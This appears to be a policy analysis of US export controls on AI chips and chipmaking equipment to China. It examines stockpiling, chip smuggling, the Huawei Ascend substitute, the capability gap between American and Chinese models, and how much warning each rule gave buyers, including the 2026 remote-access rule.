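A servicing ban would raise the share of machines that stop working each year. Nobody outside the factories knows by how much, so the table uses three assumed rates for a stock of 100 machines. A machine-year is one machine working for one year.

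| Machines lost each year | Still working after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Machine-years of work over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, with full servicing | 91 | 86 | 74 | 862 |
| 15%, with some parts and local engineers | 61 | 44 | 20 | 494 |
| 30%, with very few parts | 34 | 17 | 3 | 272 |

If a servicing ban raised the loss rate from 3 to 30 per cent a year, the machines would do about two-thirds less work over ten years. The effect would start small. Thirty of the 100 machines would stop in the first year, and a factory with spare capacity might lose less than 30 per cent of its output.

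Stored parts delay these losses only until the first type of part runs out. Suppose a factory has 100 machines, each of which uses two seals a year and one laser component every two years. If the factory has stored 400 seals and 50 laser components, the seals would last two years but the laser components only one. If each machine then stopped when its laser component failed, about 61 would still be working a year after the stored components ran out. Engineers could reuse seals from the stopped machines, but not the laser components, because those would have failed.

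Chipmaking also requires many different machines in sequence. A factory with plenty of parts for its etching machines still cannot finish a chip if its lithography machines stop.

Little is known about how many spare parts Chinese factories have stored. The toolmakers' remarks in July 2024 indicate that customers had bought both machines and spare parts early. Sales figures do not show the amount, partly because many, including the House committee's $38 billion, combine machines with parts or services.

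A servicing ban would also be hard for the United States to impose alone. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers have begun to require American and foreign toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States. Japanese or Dutch engineers could continue much of the work unless their governments joined the ban. If those governments took as long to join as they did in 2023, factories would have 114 to 177 days between the announcement and the start of the ban. A factory that doubled its orders of parts during that time could add four to six months' supply to its stock.

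Chinese suppliers could eventually replace some foreign parts, but lithography parts would be among the hardest to replace. ASML relies on a single supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, for lenses, mirrors and other critical optical parts. The House committee reported that Chinese toolmakers lack optics of similar quality and that China had not yet produced a commercially viable deep-ultraviolet machine.

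## How long it takes for a hardware shortage to show in AI models

Chinese companies have kept releasing strong AI models in the years since the October 2022 rule. Supporters of the restrictions answer that the effect comes with a delay. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers trained today's models on hardware they bought earlier.
2. That hardware ages, while the amount needed for a leading model grows.
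3. Substitutes will not arrive in time.
4. The restrictions will therefore show their effect later.

The first three steps are factual claims that may be true one year and false the next. The usual test case is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025.

### The chips behind DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. High-Flyer built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before October 2022, while Chinese companies could still buy them freely. DeepSeek later used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023.

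In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model. Its technical report gave the training time as 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost was $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The 2,048 chips were about 0.3 per cent of the 790,000 A800s and H800s that CSIS counted in China.

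DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further to reason step by step. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, the company said this extra training cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s, and acknowledged using A100s in preparatory work. Chinese companies could have bought both types of chip before the restrictions covered them, so V3 and R1 fit the first step of the argument well.

In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

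### How supporters and critics read DeepSeek's success

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, set out the delay argument in *The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025). Chinese companies were still running data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. Heim expected the real test of the restrictions to come when the Chinese data centres needed upgrading or expanding.

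Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's V3 model was roughly in line with the existing trend, because better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. He expected the most powerful systems of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips, and thought well-enforced controls could keep those chips out of China.

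Gregory Allen of CSIS put more of the blame on the first rule, which left the H800 legal for a year. On that reading, DeepSeek's success shows that regulators chose the threshold badly and were slow to correct it.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) instead concludes that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It attributes this to better use of memory and synthetic data (training material that a computer generates).

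DeepSeek's V3 is weak evidence about how a developer would cope with a full ban, and it cannot confirm that a later ban will work, because it was trained on H800 chips. Nvidia had slowed the links between these chips, but each could do AI calculations about as fast as an H100. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had to work around slow links, not a lack of modern processors.

### Whether new models still depend on old chips

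Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of breaking American export rules. He said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chip and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

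If Kratsios is right, K3 did not depend on an old stockpile. Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot was also looking for more Blackwell chips to train K3's successor, Kimi K4.

Moonshot may be one of many such cases. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 chips.

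Trade statistics provide part of the evidence. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence, but Nanos and colleagues calculate that units coming through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost. They put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Stewart (2026), in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, gives a lower Epoch AI estimate of $3 billion for chips smuggled through Malaysia.

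Legal supply also kept changing, from the H800 to the H20 and later a limited number of H200s, and Chinese developers could rent chips abroad throughout. Critics object that the delay argument has no clear starting point because a complete cut-off never happened. The objection is fair, but it also weakens the critics' own case, because strong Chinese models built under partial restrictions do not show that a strict ban would fail.

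### How much more hardware each new model needs

Only about 1 per cent of AI chips fail each year, so a shortage must come mostly from growing needs rather than ageing chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, according to CSIS, and the largest American training runs later used about 100,000.

Chinese developers also want to build bigger models. Chen reports that Kimi K4 would be much larger than K3. The next flagship model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, is due to have about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), up from 750 billion in its predecessor.

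Chinese developers have nevertheless made progress with surprisingly little extra computing. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Computing is measured in trillions of trillions of operations.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training computing | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
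| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

R1 scored about the same as Grok 3 but used roughly one-ninetieth of the computing power in training. Kimi K2 Thinking used 5 per cent more than R1 and scored almost six points higher. But it was no better than the model Alibaba had released in July, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than both. Several of the computing figures are rough, and Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

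Better algorithms, which rivals can usually copy, explain part of this efficiency. Distillation, training a model on a more capable model's answers, may explain another part. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that *Reuters* reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of distillation. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3.

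Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, saves hardware because an American company has already paid for the computing that produced those answers. It works best for catching up, since a developer needs a better model to copy from. American companies can also try to block it. A chip shortage might therefore not show in a developer's models until distillation becomes harder.

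### Huawei's chips as a substitute

DeepSeek has moved towards Huawei's Ascend chips in stages. Chinese chips have run finished models well but struggled with training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model after its main training run and can take far less computing. R1's post-training cost about 5 per cent as much as V3's main run.

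On 30 September DeepSeek released versions of its software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as an exchange between Huawei, a chip company without a leading AI developer, and DeepSeek, which "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. By early December DeepSeek was running its V4.1 Flash model for users on Ascend chips, and it published the code for this, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

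DeepSeek next plans to do the full training of its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Li (2026), *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. Liang told investors to expect the first Huawei training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. If V5 succeeds, DeepSeek will have a domestic substitute for foreign training chips about five years after the first export rule on AI chips.

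One successful model would not end a national shortage. Huawei does not publish its output, and outside estimates differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. CSIS had projected 1.9 million across 2024 and 2025, an average of 950,000 a year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend processor dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each.

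If the American stock of chips grows 2.5-fold in a year, China has to add 150 per cent of its own stock to keep the same ratio, ignoring the few chips that fail. Starting from the 4.6 million chips in CSIS's projection, China would need roughly 6.9 million new ones in 2026.

| Basis for Huawei's yearly output | Chips | Share of the 6.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler's maximum for 2025 | 200,000 | 3% |
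| Huawei's reported plan for 2026 | 800,000 | 12% |
| CSIS's average for 2024 and 2025 | 950,000 | 14% |

The calculation counts every chip equally, so it overstates Huawei's contribution if its chips are weaker than the average chip China already owns. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but they would have to make several times as many as Huawei to close the gap. Limited supplies of high-bandwidth memory may reduce Huawei's output further.

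Critics also object that a slow-acting restriction gives China time to build its own chip industry. Experts told AFP that tighter American rules reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing another reason to develop its own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). Extra time helps China catch up only if its chip supply grows faster than American purchases do. But China doesn't need to match America's total chip supply to give one or two developers enough chips for a leading model.

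### The gap between American and Chinese models

If the shortage were already severe, Chinese models should be falling further behind. Since 2023 they have trailed the best American models by four to 14 months, and by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also measures the gap, partly with unpublished tests that developers cannot prepare for. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results showed a gap of about two months, but the company chose those tests itself, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance.

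Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came somewhat closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the model, released in June, with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February on cybersecurity tasks.

| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, average | Since 2023 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, all abilities | June 2026 | 6 months |
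| GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | June 2026 | 4 months |

None of these figures suggests that the gap was widening by mid-2026. Kimi K3 then did even better in some rankings. It tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for general text on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But British and American government testers found it well below the newest leading models in cybersecurity (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

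Gaps measured in percentages look smaller still. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3 per cent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Such percentages can shrink because leading models approach full marks on a test. In CAISI's tests, for example, V4 matched GPT-5.5 at 96 per cent on one mathematics competition but scored only 44 per cent on an unpublished programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78.

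Converting scores into months adds another uncertainty. Epoch AI found that models anyone can download, a group that Chinese companies lead, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. But the average difference on its index was eight points, which corresponds to almost seven months at the long-run rate of 14 points a year. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at irregular intervals, so comparing a Chinese model with the next American one above or below it overstates or understates the gap. A change of two or three months in the gap may therefore be noise.

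### Why users may feel a shortage first

A developer trains a model once but runs it for every request. If chips are scarce, the developer can still reserve enough for one large training run by serving fewer customers.

Running a model for users can soon take as much computing as training it. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes about two. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so running it for about 44 trillion tokens takes as much computing as training it did. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would reach that total in about 44 days. Those 44 trillion tokens would take more chip time than the training run, because chips usually spend more time waiting for data when they generate text than when they train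 a model.

In 2025 Tencent prioritized its own models when it had enough chips for them but too few for its cloud customers. Demand from customers can also leave less computing power for research. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers took up most of the team's computing power.

Tests of a model's ability don't detect this kind of shortage. CAISI downloaded V4 and GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own rented Nvidia chips, so a lack of chips in China could not affect their scores. Higher prices, slower answers, usage limits or long waits for new customers would be better signs, though a sudden rise in popularity can also cause all of these.

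Huawei's Ascend chips may partly reverse the order in which a shortage affects serving customers and training models. Because they are better at running models than at training them, Chinese companies can use them to serve customers and save their Nvidia chips for training. A company with enough Ascend chips might then run short of chips for training first.

### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a 3-trillion-parameter model, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation and said the new rule on computing power abroad could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

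The delay so far is weak evidence that chip restrictions work. The remote-access rule took effect only on 19 November, and existing services have until February 2027 to obtain a licence. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule may leave it with some access.

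The forecast also suggests how much Moonshot depends on chips abroad. If training took up the whole six months between releases, doubling that interval would mean Moonshot had lost half of its computing power. If training took only three months and the other work still took three, training would have to stretch to nine months, which would mean a loss of two-thirds.

Longer intervals between releases would leave Moonshot's users with older models. If each new model is four months behind the American leaders at release, a six-month interval would let the gap grow to ten months before the next model arrives, with an average of seven. A yearly interval would let it grow to 16 months, with an average of ten. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller if other developers released models in between.

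### Forecasts and their results

A claim that a hardware shortage will affect AI models "later" cannot be proven wrong unless it includes a date. The clearest forecasts from 2025 can be at least partly checked.

| Forecast | Made in | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heim: the test comes when Chinese data centres need upgrading or expanding | January 2025 | No date given; Tencent ran short of chips for cloud customers by November 2025 |
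| Amodei: the most powerful AI will need millions of chips in 2026 or 2027 | January 2025 | Still open; in mid-2026 Chinese models trailed by months, not years |
| *AI 2027*: in mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power and is about six months behind | April 2025 | Close on both counts |
| CSIS: China receives 1.9 million H20s and similar chips in 2024 and 2025 | 2025 | Probably too high, because H20 sales stopped in April 2025 |
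| CSIS: pooling scarce chips stops working when one model needs millions, perhaps by 2030 | 2025 | Too early to judge |

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, came closest, predicting a lasting disadvantage for China by that point rather than a sudden collapse. Epoch AI puts China's share of the computing power added since 2022 at about 10 per cent, and CAISI measured gaps of six and eight months.

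The delays described earlier can be used to estimate when a shortage would first affect AI models. Chinese buyers lost legal access to the H20 in April 2025. If they had stockpiled a year's purchases and their needs grew 2.5-fold a year, the chips would have lasted about 8.5 months. Installation, training and release would take another 12 months, so the effect would appear around the end of 2026. Smuggled chips and overseas rentals would delay it further.

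Rented computing power cannot be stockpiled, so the remote-access rule should take effect faster. Moonshot could have less computing power as soon as its access ends, perhaps in February 2027. Assuming the same 12-month lag before new models appear, the effect should be visible by about February 2028.

Even a complete halt in supply would widen the gap only gradually. If American computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and better methods make each chip four times as productive each year, as Amodei estimated, the combined gain is tenfold a year. A country with a tenth of the computing power but the same methods would then be one year behind. If its stock of chips stopped growing, it would fall behind by a further factor of 2.5 each year, adding about five months to the gap annually.

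A seven-month gap between models would grow to about 12 months after one year of real scarcity and 17 after two. A 12-month gap is still within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI has observed since 2023, so it could take almost two years for the gap to stand out clearly from past variation.

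## How much warning a new rule gives

How long buyers can put off a shortage depends partly on how early they learn that a restriction is coming. Official dates are a poor guide to this. BIS published the remote-access rule on 19 November 2026 and put it into force the same day, but the House of Representatives had passed a bill on the subject in January, and the trade press had reported in August that officials were considering such limits.

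### When buyers learn of a plan

The notice window opens when buyers can foresee a restriction, which usually happens gradually. A bill in Congress, a leak from officials and a draft at the White House budget office each make a ban look more likely. In the earlier example of a $20,000 chip, doubling the chance of a ban doubled the amount worth buying in advance. A leak can therefore set off a rush of early buying even if it gives no date.

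Leaks usually reveal the target of a rule before its details. A buyer of high-bandwidth memory only has to know that memory is at risk, but an early leak is less useful to a buyer of processors who cannot tell where the new performance limit will fall. According to Morrison Foerster, companies had generally expected some of the changes in the remote-access rule but not others.

The table measures each window from the official announcement and from the first sign that buyers are known to have had.

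| Rule | First sign | Announced | Binding | Warning from announcement | Warning from first sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 chip rule, as planned | By August 2023 | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 31 days | About 3 months or more |
| October 2023 chip rule, for Nvidia | By August 2023 | 17 October 2023 | 23 October 2023 | 6 days | About 2 months or more |
| December 2024 memory rule | Press reports months earlier | 2 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 29 days | Several months |
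| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 or earlier | 13 January 2025 | Due 15 May 2025, never enforced | 122 days | At least 122 days |
| Return of the Affiliates Rule after its suspension | 10 November 2025 | 10 November 2025 | January 2027 at the earliest | 14 months | 14 months |
| Remote-access rule, new chips | 31 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 4 days | 80 days |
| Remote-access rule, existing services | 31 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 17 February 2027 | 94 days | 170 days |

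The October 2023 rule shows that buyers cannot rely on the official delay before a rule takes effect. BIS had allowed a month, but six days in, officials told Nvidia to stop shipping. Buyers who had counted on the remaining weeks lost them and have a reason to order sooner next time.

The months of press reports before the December 2024 rule was announced, when sales were still unrestricted, mattered more to memory buyers than the 29 days after the announcement.

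### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Affiliates Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies 120 days from publication to comply. Shipments already on their way on 15 May 2025 had until 14 June to arrive, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), and some security requirements for approved data centres would not have started until January 2026.

A new president took office a week after the announcement. In February, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) noted that the rule would take effect in May unless the Trump administration overhauled it. BIS dropped the rule that May, after protests from industry and allied governments. The long wait gave buyers time to stock up, but it also gave opponents time to get rid of the rule. Buyers who expected the opponents to succeed had little reason to order early.

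The abandoned rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster says this left companies unsure about the parts that only codified older BIS guidance.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 has the longest window in the table. It extends the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, so the restrictions should have returned on 10 November 2026.

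On 5 November, four days before the suspension was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed an extension to 10 January 2027. The bureau had not yet considered the public comments on the original rule. The trade newspaper DIGITIMES linked the extension to the US-China trade truce (*US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026).

A suspension works much like a notice window because companies already know the text of the rule that may return. An unlisted subsidiary has had 14 months to order goods it may later need a licence to buy. Its parent could also reduce its stake to below half, which would weaken the rule permanently. But companies that expect the truce to last may have done neither.

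### The remote-access rule

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, so data centres abroad could serve Chinese companies. Critics called this the "cloud loophole".

On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled hardware directly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as an expansion of the agency's authority. Gibson Dunn, in *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), thought that making chip exports conditional on control of the services the chips later supported came close to the limit of what BIS could do under existing law. Chinese customers therefore had some reason to expect no new restrictions on remote use until the bill became law.

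BIS issued its rule without waiting for the bill. An exporter needs a licence for chips that it knows will go into a data centre serving Chinese companies on a large scale, but the rule does not cover the rental itself. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes this as a narrowing of BIS's earlier position rather than a complete reversal.

The plan became public in stages. On 31 August, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that restrictions might extend from chip shipments to the remote use of chips. Before BIS announced the rule, two people familiar with the process told The Information that the Commerce Department was finalising it. BIS announced the rule on Sunday 15 November, filed it for public inspection on Monday and put it into force on Thursday.

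The rule also applies to chips already in data centres. If a centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, as BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. Officials will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

Most buyers in five countries now need a licence because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American-owned buyers are exempt only if the exporter reports the sales monthly.

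In practice, the 30-day savings clause for shipments under way lasts until Monday 21 December, because the thirtieth day is a Saturday. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports.

The United States cannot easily remove chips from a building in Malaysia, so it threatens to block the owner's next delivery. This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but less serious to one that already has all the chips it wants. BIS also says it may put foreign companies on the Entity List and restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

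### How sellers, lenders and data centres responded

Investors reacted before the rule took effect. On 17 November shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company with data-centre business, fell as much as 19 per cent during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The next day Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply with the US rules. The country had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

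Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report in the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues. If the halt includes American-owned buyers, it goes further than the rule requires. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, reportedly told customers in those countries that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks paused loans for related projects.

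By 25 November sellers were offering thousands of B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips. Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, told CNBC that the increase in offers came directly from the rule. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centres were also offering spare capacity to American customers and that rental prices had dipped.

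SemiAnalysis counts a total of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which cites the firm's article of 4 December. Some of that business may resume if BIS grants licences, since the total includes delays as well as cancellations. The firm, which sells detailed supply-chain data, published the figure only about two weeks after the rule took effect, and there is no other published count to compare it with.

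The resale offers are the opposite of stockpiling. Data centres had until February to obtain licences, but some owners decided within days to sell. Exporters to Russia seem to have behaved similarly after 2022, winding down business they expected to lose. A notice window can shorten the effective delay if sellers' fear of the rule outweighs buyers' eagerness to buy before it takes effect.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that demand for its chips was far greater than supply, so data centres that lose Chinese customers will probably find other tenants. That would reduce the data centres' losses, but the capacity may no longer be available by the time Chinese developers have a licence.

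Some of the chips could still reach China. Stan reports that B300 servers remained on sale in Shenzhen's grey market after the rule. If Chinese buyers get resold chips this way, they will have replaced rented computing power with their own hardware, which is harder for the United States to cut off.

### Why rented computing time cannot be stored

A company can stockpile chips it owns, since they can sit in a warehouse for a year and then run for several more. It can't stockpile rented chip time, because any hour it doesn't use is lost.

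Suppose a Chinese developer learns that it will lose its foreign supply in 90 days. If it buys 1,000 extra chips, brings them to China and loses 1 per cent of them a year, it will get about 2,960 chip-years of computing over the next three years. If it rents 1,000 extra chips for the 90 days instead, it will get about 247 chip-years before its access ends, or one-twelfth as much.

A long contract does not solve the problem either. A developer that has paid for three years of computing time is entitled to it, but the data centre may need a licence to provide it. If the data centre can't get one, the developer could lose both the computing time and its money.

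A developer can store what it produces with rented computing time. It can postpone experiments, put all its rented chips into one large training run and keep the finished model. DeepSeek's V3 took about 57 days to train, so a run of that length would fit into the 90 days that existing services have. A developer can also use the time to generate synthetic data for later training. But it would still need chips to run the model for users.

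Developers may also find ways to keep renting. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies may train models inside China and run them for users abroad. One likely reason is that a training run needs a large group of closely connected chips, while users' requests can go to many small sites. A data centre below the threshold needs no licence for its Chinese customers, though the rule adds together sites that share work over a network. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

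### Ways to shorten the window

Shortening the warning period matters most when sellers have chips to spare. If they can deliver at three times the normal rate, one month of warning lets buyers stockpile two months' worth of normal purchases, and four months lets them stockpile eight. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, those stockpiles last about 1.9 and 6.2 months. When sellers have no extra chips to deliver, as was nearly true of Nvidia's A800s and H800s in October 2023, even a long warning period adds little to stockpiles.

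The simplest way to reduce warning is to put a rule into force immediately, without prior public comment, as the exemption in section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act allows. This would have removed 122 days of official warning for the AI Diffusion Rule, but only four days for the remote-access rule, because most of the warning for that rule came from earlier reports.

A rule issued in haste, however, may need correcting later. The December 2024 rule ran to about 46,600 words as published, and the next month BIS issued another rule that amended and clarified it and gave the public until 14 March to comment. Some of those changes might have been unnecessary if companies had seen a draft, though a text of that length would probably have needed corrections anyway.

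Letters to individual companies are faster still. BIS stopped H20 exports that way in April 2025 without giving buyers any official warning. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had argued that BIS could block H20 shipments immediately under its existing power over exports for supercomputers. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the chip ran trained models 20 per cent faster than the banned H100.

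A letter works well when one or two companies sell the product, as with the leading AI chips. It would be a clumsy way to control hundreds of data centres, because each operator would need a separate letter. Competitors that receive no letter can keep selling. The recipient may also be left with goods it cannot sell, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion after the H20 letter.

Officials can avoid a stockpiling window by setting limits that already cover the next product. If the 2022 rule had applied regardless of link speed and the 2023 rule had limited memory speed, buyers would never have had a legal A800, H800 or H20 to stockpile during the year or more that officials took to respond.

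Broad limits catch products that pose little risk. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, complained that the AI Diffusion Rule covered "a vast array of mainstream computing products", including older chips already in use. Limits written for future chips also go out of date as ordinary products get faster, so officials have to keep revising them.

Allied governments could announce their rules on the same day as the United States. In 2023 buyers took deliveries during the gap between the American rule and the allied ones, which was 329 days for the Dutch rule. But if the United States had waited for the Dutch, American toolmakers could have kept selling to advanced Chinese factories for those 329 days too. Joint action also makes leaks more likely, because more officials know about the plan. It is most useful for chipmaking machines, where Japanese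 and Dutch companies can replace American suppliers, and less useful for AI chips, where American designers lead.

Leaks are the hardest source of advance warning to control. Other warnings are official, because Congress debates bills in public and the White House budget office announces when it has received a significant draft rule. The official record classes the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 rule as non-significant, and such rules do not normally go through budget office review, but the press still reported the plan for months.

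A smaller drafting team might keep a secret better. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, an arrangement that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen, according to Stan. BIS has not said whether the aim was secrecy, and the press learned of the plan anyway. Leaving BIS's specialists out of the drafting would also exclude some of the people most likely to notice a mistake.

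### What companies and allies gain from notice

Companies want a chance to comment before a rule is published, which helps officials avoid mistakes, and time to comply afterwards. The AI Diffusion Rule gave them time to comply but no chance to comment before publication. In April 2025 comments, SIA (2025) called the approach "poorly calibrated" and said officials had lacked accurate data and industry expertise. Chip companies had a commercial interest in weaker limits, but they also know better than officials which products a technical threshold will catch.

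Companies need time to comply properly with a new rule. Under the remote-access rule, a data-centre operator has to find out who ultimately owns each customer and whether its sites count as linked because they share work. It may then have to separate the computing power it supplies to Chinese companies from the rest. An operator that rushes this work in a week could cut off lawful customers or unknowingly keep serving unlawful ones.

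Fairness is another argument for notice. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Some of those investors signed Chinese tenants when American rules allowed it. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements, so operators may worry about past as well as future business. But the House vote in January was a warning that the rules might change, and investors who signed contracts afterwards took a known risk.

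Sudden rules can also make other governments less willing to help the United States enforce them. Malaysian officials can check what happens inside a data centre in Johor more easily than American officials can. The trade minister's call to comply suggests that the short notice did not immediately end Malaysia's cooperation, although the threat of import restrictions gave the country a strong reason to cooperate.

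The remote-access rule handles this conflict by giving less notice for new chips, which buyers could stockpile, than for existing services, which cannot be stored. Chip buyers had four days from the announcement, and existing services had 94. The longer period lets Chinese customers use the rented chips for three more months at most, whereas three months of unrestricted chip sales could have supplied them for years.

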